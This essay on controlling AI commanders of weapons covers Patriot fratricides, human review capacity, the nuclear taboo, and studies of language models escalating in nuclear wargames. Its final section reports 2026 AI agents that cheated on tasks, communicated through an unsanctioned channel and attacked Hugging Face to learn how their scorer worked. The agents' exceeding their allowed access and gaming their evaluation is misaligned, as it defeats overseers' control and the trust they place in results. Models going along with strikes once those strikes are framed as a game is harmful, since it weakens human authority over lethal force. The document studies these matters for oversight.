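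On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal, had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers had poor information about other aircraft in the area. They were watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

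The soldiers fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003). The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). It listed the soldiers' training to react quickly and trust the system among the causes.

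Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This crude lock failed within two weeks. Radio interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

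After the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision practically took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

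Here commanders chose negative control over speed, even for missile defence, where the case for speed is strongest. Patriot's record in the war helps explain why. American Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were against their own side, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in those weeks, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which works out to one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. Even such rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

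The board recommended giving operators more control, but accepted that a largely automatic system would be necessary under heavy missile attack. If Iraq had been firing hundreds of missiles a day, the Air Force could hardly have taken away the Patriots' authority to fire. Commanders will probably treat an AI commander the same way, tightening control after a scandal if the war is going well and tolerating mistakes if it isn't.

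The standby rule failed because the same order meant both "get ready" and "attack". An AI commander's permit could have the same flaw. Suppose the AI has forty attacks queued when its overnight permit expires, and an officer signs a new permit in the morning so that planning can continue. If his signature also releases the queued attacks, he may have ordered all forty without knowing it. Renewing the AI's authority and releasing its attacks should be separate steps.

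### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* gives the same number for the whole first week, but the sworn declaration of 2,000 targets in 96 hours fits Bloomberg's faster pace better. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel together were hitting more targets a day than in any of their recent campaigns, and about twice as many as Israel hit in the first days of its Gaza campaign.

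A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to check a target properly. Reviewers can take longer than that if they work in parallel. The number needed on duty at once is the number of attacks per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. If a review takes 20 minutes, that is 1,000 ÷ 24 × ⅓, or about 14 people.

| Campaign | Attacks per day | One attack every | Reviewers on duty, at 20 minutes each |
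|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 |
| Iran, after day 10 | 300 to 500 | 3 to 5 minutes | 5 to 7 |
| Imagined campaign of 5,000 weapons in 30 days | 167 | 9 minutes | 3 |

Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives the figures for later in the war. Keeping 14 people on duty around the clock takes 42 people on eight-hour shifts, plus a few to cover illness. Even if each review took two hours, the first day in Iran would have needed 84 people on duty and about 250 in all. That is a lot of trained officers, but a country that can hit 1,000 targets in a day should be able to provide them.

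They could also do much of the work before the war. Many first-day targets are buildings and bases that have been on target lists for years. Reviewing 1,000 of them for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, which ten people could finish in a little over four working days. The first day of a planned war may therefore be the easiest to check in advance, even though it is the fastest.

Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said that AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. If AI saves several hours of assembling a file, an officer can spend 20 minutes reading it and the whole process will still be much faster.

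Approval doesn't seem to have set the pace later in the war either. Park explains that the pace fell after day 10 because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was probably running out too, and planners had to find new targets, confirm what they were and work out how to attack them. Confirming a target is a kind of review, so review did take some time. But skipping it would have given planners a longer list of worse targets, and crews would still have needed rest.

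### When more reviewers don't help

Hiring more reviewers lets a headquarters check more attacks, but doesn't make any single check faster. If a launcher will be gone in ten minutes, a 20-minute review will finish too late however many reviewers the headquarters has. Two officers can split a check, with one looking at the map while the other looks at the video, but someone still has to combine their findings.

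Sudden bursts of work are another problem. Suppose the AI commander's drones find 200 launchers within ten minutes, and each needs a five-minute check. Keeping up would take 100 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do for the rest of the day, and bored people make poor reviewers. The general who commanded the Army's air-defence school after the Patriot shootdowns described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley argues from long experience that people are very bad at this kind of watching, and that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

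Adding reviewers also doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty record, such as the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

Fourteen people who each check single targets may also miss a problem with the plan as a whole. For example, strikes on radars may each be lawful but together look like the start of an invasion. Somebody has to look at the entire plan, which takes a few experienced people several hours, and they usually have that much time at that level.

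Officers may feel pressure to hurry even when they have time. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". In the earlier formula, this means the harm from failing to act is recorded every time. Vincent describes no matching record for hasty approvals. That emphasis may be right when a drone is heading towards an air base, which has minutes at most to respond. It would do more harm if officers got used to the same rule when approving a list of bridges to strike.

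### Jammed communications

If jamming cuts reviewers off from the weapons, they cannot approve an attack, however many of them there are. Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals all along the front. In February 2025 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones under manual control.

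That huge gain explains why armies want autonomy in drones. But most of these systems take over only for the last part of the flight, after a pilot has chosen the target, so they require much less trust than a drone that finds its own target.

Armies also have ways to counter jamming that keep the pilot in control. By 2025 both sides were flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Radio jamming can't disrupt the signal, though the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break. Communications can also fail without jamming. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission, and an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian command had broken down in places.

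All this is a better argument for autonomous drones than for an AI commander. An AI at a headquarters has to reach its drones over the same radio links as a human officer, and if those links are jammed, neither can give the drones new orders. The link between the AI and its human supervisors is much easier to protect, because both can be far behind the front and connected by buried cable. Jamming would justify an unsupervised AI commander mainly if the AI ran at the front, perhaps spread across the drones, and people could not reach it.

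### Planning against a machine

Supporters of AI command can reply that the slower decisions won't stay slow. According to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner, the combination of Maven and Claude was "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" in Iran. If an enemy's AI can change its plan every few minutes, a human staff that needs a day will always be responding to a plan the enemy has already dropped.

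Recent US Air Force trials suggest that machines can plan much faster than people. In one trial in 2025, human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while AI software produced ten in about eight seconds. Robert Claude, a general involved in the trials, said that not all of the machine's plans were workable. In a later trial in the same series, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's options were viable, compared with 48% of those from human teams, who took about 19 minutes.

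The trials tested responses to particular events in an air battle, where minutes already mattered. Planning a ten-day campaign involves more guesswork about what the enemy's leaders will do and is harder to score. The results also don't settle how to use the time saved. A headquarters that gets its options in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes could give an officer 15 minutes to choose between them and still be as fast as before, which would be well worth doing if 3% of the options are bad.

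An enemy with its own AI might not leave a commander a quarter of an hour to approve an action. How much that matters depends on how long the rest of the operation takes. Suppose a bombing campaign runs on a 48-hour cycle of planning, flying and checking results. If AI reduces 24 hours of planning to almost nothing, the cycle still takes about 24 hours, because aircraft fly no faster than before. Adding an hour for human approval lengthens it by about 4%, which would change the outcome of few campaigns.

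Drones could shorten the rest of the cycle as well. They need no sleep, and an army can store thousands of them close to the front. If drones could find a target, strike it and report back within an hour, a 20-minute approval would make each cycle a third longer. Over a day, the unsupervised side would get 24 cycles and the supervised side 18. That difference might well decide a battle, and it is the strongest argument for an AI commander that doesn't wait for approval. The argument applies to dense fighting over short distances, but it is much weaker for a campaign against airfields hundreds of kilometres away, where the flight alone can take hours.

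No two militaries using such planners have yet fought each other. Until that happens, generals will have to guess whether the enemy's AI is that fast, and fear of falling behind could lead them to remove the approval step before they need to.

### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders have long had a way to give weapons more freedom when a battle speeds up and to take it back later. It is called weapons control status, and has three levels:

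- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

A commander can change the status for a whole region with one short message, or set different levels for different areas. In 1957, American batteries near the border needed a Canadian commander's agreement to fire over Canada, according to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. He normally approved targets one at a time, but could switch to tight or free if the battle required it.

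An AI commander could work under the same three levels. On a quiet night it might be on "hold", preparing plans and asking an officer to approve each attack. If the enemy began a large missile attack, the general could set it to "free" against launchers inside a marked area and leave it on "hold" against everything else. That way he would not have to choose in peacetime between an AI that always asks for approval and one that never does. The drones would have to check the status themselves, as with the signed permits described earlier.

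The status also needs a default for when messages stop getting through. The American rules of 1957 favoured "always". An officer below the division commander could order batteries to hold fire, but they were automatically released from the order unless the division commander confirmed it immediately. If communications in a sector broke down completely, the local anti-aircraft commander could set the status himself. Those rules made sense for crews waiting for Soviet bombers, because a battery stuck on hold might have let the bombers destroy a city.

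A 1956 plan handled broken communications in stages. Normally a computerized centre would assign targets to all the batteries in its area. If it failed, a neighbouring centre would take over, and then a manual centre. Each battery would choose its own targets only if all of these had failed. According to NORAD's history of the period, General Partridge wanted central control that a commander could hand down to lower levels immediately.

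For an AI commander, the default after losing contact could depend on the mission. Drones defending an airfield could go to weapons free, because the threat is close and they have seconds to act. Drones sent to attack airfields could go to hold, because runways don't move and the strike can wait until contact is restored.

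## The nuclear taboo and attitudes to machines that kill

So far the case for negative control has rested on weighing the harm an unauthorized attack would do against the delay a safeguard would cause. But many people reject nuclear weapons without weighing the two. If that aversion led governments to lock the weapons, they would probably put similar locks on an AI commander only if people came to feel the same aversion to machines that kill.

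### Three accounts of non-use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and scholars disagree about why. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) credits a taboo against using nuclear weapons first, by which she means the belief that first use is wrong, not the record of non-use. People expect awful consequences from breaking the taboo, and think a single nuclear explosion in war would put the world in a new and unpredictable situation. The taboo covers small battlefield weapons as well as large bombs. It is looser than most taboos in that states may own the weapons and openly prepare to use them.

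Tannenwald shows that in the 1950s many American leaders expected the opposite outcome. Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. Two years later General James Gavin wrote that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. She gives four explanations for why this did not happen:

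- Protest movements put pressure on governments. A 1950 petition to ban the bomb, launched by the communist-led World Peace Council, quickly gathered 500 million signatures.
- The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on nuclear use, partly to discredit a weapon on which the United States relied.
- Some leaders, Truman among them, were personally horrified by the bomb.
- Each year without nuclear use made the next use look more like a breach of custom.

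Tannenwald writes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the taboo was tentative through the 1950s and began to prevail only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. She traces how it discouraged American leaders from using nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies reach unspoken agreements, thought revulsion played a part but gave more weight to the clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Enemies who want to limit a war need a limit that both can recognize without discussing it. "No nuclear weapons" works better than "only small nuclear weapons" because each side would have its own idea of what counts as small. A small nuclear weapon may do less damage than a large conventional raid, but an army that used one would still have crossed the line, and nobody could say where the next limit was. Tannenwald replies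 that people had to draw the line, which did not come with the technology, and then defend it when engineers designed smaller weapons that blurred it.

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, argued in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that "taboo" is too strong a word. Nuclear states plan for first use and sometimes threaten it, so they don't treat it as unthinkable. He described non-use as a tradition that states keep because it serves their interests. A government that broke it would look reckless and encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons and use them. Leaders could therefore abandon the tradition if they thought the stakes were high enough.

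On all three accounts, a leader has reason to fear an unauthorized launch as much as an ordered one. A nuclear strike by a rogue officer would end the record of non-use that Paul thinks governments value. The enemy would see that the strike had crossed Schelling's line and might not believe it was a mistake. But armies fire thousands of conventional missiles in a war, so one more, launched by an AI commander outside its orders, sets no precedent. The launch might still be a disaster, but only because of what the missile hit.

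### What Americans say they would accept

Surveys have found that Americans feel much less horror of nuclear weapons than the word "taboo" suggests. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave several hundred Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and just over half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, which fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

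In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017), two of the same researchers, posed a much harsher choice by updating the decision Truman faced in 1945. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could march on Tehran, losing perhaps 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

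About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and approval hardly changed when the toll rose to 2 million. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that he thought the lack of a drop was politically very significant. An even larger share approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, so some people, though not many, objected to the nuclear weapon itself.

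*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iran scenario in a 2024 online survey of 2,957 American adults, varying the number of soldiers at risk. Respondents had to choose the option they preferred, which is a stricter test than asking whether they would approve of a president's decision. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when no figure was given for American deaths to 50% when 40,000 were expected. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Across the study, about 70% of answers favoured continuing the ground war.

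In a UMass Amherst survey, however, 83% of Americans said that a nuclear strike on an area full of civilians should never be legal, and people with military training agreed just as often. This doesn't contradict the other results, because many people will support a general rule but make an exception when told that 20,000 soldiers will otherwise die. Opinion on the actual bombing of Japan has also changed. War on the Rocks cites a 1945 poll in which 22.7% of respondents wished that Truman had dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2015, only 2.9% held that view.

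In the 2024 survey, half the respondents first had to choose between the ground war and the strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% chose the strike. The researchers then offered them the 100,000-death strike as a third option, and total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40%. Some respondents described the less deadly strike as a bargain. Decision-support software that drafts a general's options could influence him in a similar way, even if it never exceeded its authority and he approved every attack himself.

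These surveys measure what people say about an imaginary war, and no president has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Leaders can therefore show very strong restraint in practice even when polls find weak aversion to nuclear use. We should be cautious about polls on AI weapons too, because they could equally lead us to underestimate or overestimate what governments will do.

### Whether the taboo produced the locks

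The taboo is a norm against all nuclear use, but it may also have moved governments to guard against unauthorized use. The best evidence is Truman's explanation for keeping the early bombs away from the armed forces. Tannenwald recounts that Truman said the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it "differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that". The day after Nagasaki, he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. His revulsion seems to have led fairly directly to civilian custody of the bombs.

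But this was one man's revulsion, and the American public was not much troubled by the bomb at the time. The taboo also does not explain the timing of later controls well. The Air Force began its safety reviews in 1957, the year Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably gain conventional status. According to Tannenwald, the taboo began to take hold after the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons in NATO four months before the crisis. The Eisenhower administration was resisting the taboo when its officials demanded measures against unauthorized launches. They evidently thought that a weapon fit for normal use could still need protection against unauthorized use by their own side.

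In South Asia too, tight control of nuclear weapons does not seem to depend on a strong taboo. Tannenwald (2021), in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, finds the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India, yet both countries control their weapons tightly in peacetime. Britain does not use coded locks on its nuclear weapons, even though campaigners there marched against the bomb for decades.

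The taboo may have caused the controls, with leaders guarding nuclear weapons closely because people had come to see them as uniquely wrong. Alternatively, fear of what the weapons could do may have produced the taboo and the controls separately. The second explanation better fits the dates and the cases of India and Pakistan.

Destructive power is a weaker explanation for the locks on the smallest nuclear weapons. If leaders had been responding only to destructive power, they would have had little reason to lock an atomic artillery shell while leaving large conventional weapons unlocked. Kennedy's order covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, whatever its size. This suggests that leaders treated nuclear weapons as a separate category, as a taboo or one of Schelling's lines would lead them to do. Fear of theft may be part of the reason, because a shell is easier to carry off than a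 missile, but I would not leave the taboo out of the explanation altogether.

Poison gas offers a rough check on whether a taboo against a weapon leads governments to put locks on it. The stigma against gas was older than the nuclear taboo and, by 1945, stronger. President Roosevelt had publicly called gas inhumane, and the main armies of the Second World War did not use it on the battlefield against each other. Yet no gas shell is publicly known to have had a coded lock, and most governments eventually agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. A strong norm against a weapon may therefore lead to abolition more readily than to locks, which suit a weapon that a government intends to keep.

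The controls can also shape the taboo. Tannenwald argues that Truman's early policies, including civilian custody, set the bomb apart from other weapons and created a way of thinking in which the taboo developed. The UN definition of weapons of mass destruction reinforced this in 1948.

The three readings of the nuclear case imply different things for AI command. If the taboo caused the controls, militaries will put locks on AI commanders only after a norm against machine killing takes hold, and they will lock small systems as well as large ones. If fear caused both the taboo and the controls, controls on AI could arrive before any public norm, perhaps after a frightening accident, and would concentrate on the systems that direct the most weapons. If controls help to create norms, an army that now required special permits for AI commanders for purely practical reasons might teach its officers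 to see them as a separate category.

### Opinion on machines that kill

The broadest recent survey found unease about killer robots, but nothing like a taboo. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used interviews by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI that differed in whether they were lethal and how much a person controlled them. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

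Jungherr and colleagues call the public "conditionally permissive". People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but that principle had little bearing on their views of the other uses. Belief that AI in general is beneficial was the best predictor of overall support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity, because if AI is dangerous, it is worse to face an enemy who has it when you do not. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, which fits this explanation.

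In experiments reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. More recent work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which Jungherr and colleagues cite, distinguishes people who object on moral grounds from those whose objection depends on how well the weapons perform. The second group could shrink as the technology improves.

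Evidence about officers is thinner. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support adopting AI weapons without trusting them. Such an officer might welcome a lock because it would let him use a system he doubted. But he might also use the system unlocked if he thought the enemy was doing the same.

In these surveys, people object less to both nuclear weapons and machines that kill when using them would save soldiers' lives, but that situation arises far more often with AI. An American president has seldom faced a plausible case for using a nuclear weapon to save thousands of troops, while a battalion commander in Ukraine can save some of his soldiers on most days by sending a machine instead. The norm against machine killing would have to withstand that pressure continually, without the decades of non-use that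 strengthened the nuclear taboo.

Three of Tannenwald's four explanations for the nuclear taboo could also support such a norm. Protest movements against killer robots exist, and in November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting international rules. Some states that lack the weapons want to restrict those that have them. Individual leaders could still act as Truman did. The fourth explanation, custom, currently works against a norm, because each drone that chooses its own target without causing an outcry makes the next one seem more normal. That may not prevent a norm from forming, since Radford and Gavin also thought nuclear weapons were becoming ordinary before the taboo developed.

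### Why a machine's decision is hard to see

Seismometers and satellites can detect a nuclear explosion, and laboratories can identify the radioactive material it leaves. But a building destroyed by a drone looks the same whether an officer picked the target, approved it in three seconds or knew nothing about it. The evidence is in the attacker's computer logs, which the attacker has good reason to keep secret. An enemy who suspected that a machine had made the decision could rarely prove it, and so could rarely hold the attacker to the kind of limit Schelling described.

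It is also hard to say which weapons should be off limits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics find the American definition of autonomous weapons broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which armed forces have used for generations. Israel deployed the Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out radars, in the late 1980s. Anyone drafting a ban on machines that select targets would have to include these weapons or justify exempting them.

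Other definitions are too narrow. One influential version, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help. That leaves out nearly everything now in service. It would also miss advisory software that in practice determines whom an army kills. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead put extra scrutiny on any system that relies on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves those decisions. This is a sensible rule for testing, but it gives enemies nothing simple to recognize, because it covers both targeting advisers and AI commanders.

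The clearest limit on AI so far relies on the older distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is hard to verify, but it is clear which weapons it covers. It would not apply to an AI commander of conventional forces.

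This problem affects negative control less than it affects an international norm. A government can see its own logs and knows which of its systems can send attack orders, so it could lock an AI commander without first agreeing with anyone on what counts as a machine's decision. But the lock would lack the support that the taboo gives nuclear controls. If an army quietly loosened it in wartime, neither the public nor the enemy would be likely to notice.

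### How AI models behave in nuclear crises

Human crews share the nuclear taboo to some extent, which probably makes them less likely to launch without orders. AI models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the same reluctance. Researchers began testing this with wargames in 2024, when two studies found that the language models available then tended to escalate.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender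 to all-out nuclear war.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%, but they rarely carried out strategic attacks. No model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not impede escalation.

The models behaved very differently under deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a time limit and won 75% of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. An AI commander with ten days to keep an enemy air force on the ground might likewise take much greater risks on the ninth day, even if it had behaved cautiously in open-ended trials.

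Some of the escalation behind the 95% figure may reflect the rules of the game. Every game ended with a clear winner, 86% of them by knockout, so a model that backed down could expect to lose. Payne also had the program occasionally replace a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and unauthorized acts. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about it, so the opponent might well retaliate against what looked like a deliberate attack. The sample is also small, at 21 games between three models.

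The models may also have treated the exercise as a game, in which nobody dies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. This suggests the refusals depend heavily on wording. An army's software might describe a real attack in equally abstract terms, and models might then go along with it.

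Jensen and colleagues, of CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with real countries in the leading role and asked them to choose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% and 23% of answers, but no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9%. Gemini, which had the highest rate of nuclear use, also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

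The two results are closer than they look because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap could come from one side's escalation provoking the other's, the pressure to win, or differences between the models.

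Neither study found the fixed refusal that a taboo implies. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time. A person who found nuclear use unthinkable would not be expected to change their answer because the options were reordered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues report that, in the study that presented the decision as a game, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

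OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, and those may behave differently, but an army would have to establish that for each new version. Neither study measured the kind of restraint that an AI commander of conventional forces needs. Conventional weapons carry no taboo that the model could have learned, so it would have to hold back from an effective, ordinary strike simply because nobody had authorized it. A drone that checks a signed permit can enforce that limit without relying on the model's restraint.

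## Why human commanders are trusted without locks

Armies rely on human commanders to restrain themselves. An artillery officer needs no code to fire his shells, and a captain whose tanks are in range of a town could start a battle there. Governments that lock nuclear shells still trust thousands of officers with unlocked conventional weapons, for reasons that may not apply to an AI commander.

### How officers earn their freedom

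The Prussian army developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when its forces had become too large and scattered for one general to direct. Under this system, a colonel might tell a captain to hold a bridge until dawn so that a supply column can cross. If the enemy starts crossing by boat a mile downstream, the captain can move his guns to stop them without asking, because he knows why the bridge matters, whereas the column might be lost if he had to wait for a code to unlock them.

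The colonel can allow this because he has good reason to expect the captain to use his freedom well. The army has trained the captain for years, and several superiors have watched him work and promoted him. He shares the army's purpose and can use it to fill gaps in his orders, so nobody has to tell him not to shell a friendly village. He also has a lot to lose, since a reckless attack could get him killed and one that killed civilians could disgrace him for life. A court-martial can punish him too, and under American military law, wilfully disobeying a superior officer in wartime can carry the death penalty.

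A commander's soldiers are another check, because they have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American troops killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, protected a group of villagers by landing between them and the troops. But most of the company did not refuse, and the army convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest. These checks are therefore far from reliable, even with human officers.

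A good officer can also make a bad mistake with every support in place. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same target, so he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

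Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions in close ground combat but never make them, because they compute rather than judge. His own story only weakly supports this, since human judgement failed in it and he thinks AI might have spotted a contradiction in the reports. The story better supports a different reason for trust, which is that a commander can leave subordinates alone much more safely if they report their own mistakes at once.

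### Deciding how closely to watch

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control of the military as a principal-agent problem, an idea from economics. A principal, such as an employer, gives work to an agent who may want something different and whom he cannot watch all the time. In Feaver's version, the principals are political leaders and the agents are the armed forces. An agent "works" if he does what the leaders want and "shirks" if he does something else, so a general who energetically pursues a wider war than the president ordered is shirking.

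Leaders first choose how closely to monitor the military. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk, knowing that they may be caught and that leaders may or may not punish them. In simplified form, an officer will exceed his orders if

B > d × q × P

B is how much a commander gains by exceeding his orders, d is the chance that leaders find out, q is the chance that they punish him if they do, and P is how much the punishment would hurt. Suppose B is 10, P is 40, d is 0.5 and q is 0.4. The expected punishment is 8, which is less than his gain, so he exceeds his orders. If closer monitoring raises d to 0.9, the expected punishment rises to 14.4, and he obeys. But if leaders never punish anyone, q is zero and monitoring doesn't deter him at all.

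Monitoring also takes up leaders' time and slows officers down, so leaders should do more of it only when the harm they expect to prevent outweighs the lost time and delay. The earlier formula for judging a safeguard took the chance of unauthorized use as given, and Feaver's model helps explain what determines that chance.

Leaders can also reduce B by choosing agents who share their goals. Promotion boards do this, as does the screening of people who handle nuclear weapons. A government that fears a coup is less sure of its officers' aims and has more reason to watch them. For most officers in a stable democracy, B is small, punishment is credible and close monitoring would be expensive, so the model predicts that leaders will give them a lot of freedom.

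### AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

Three sets of disclosures in 2026 give some idea of these inputs for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had told each agent to break into a practice program, working alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The three investigators, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information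 from their report.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but expected an automatic scorer to disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

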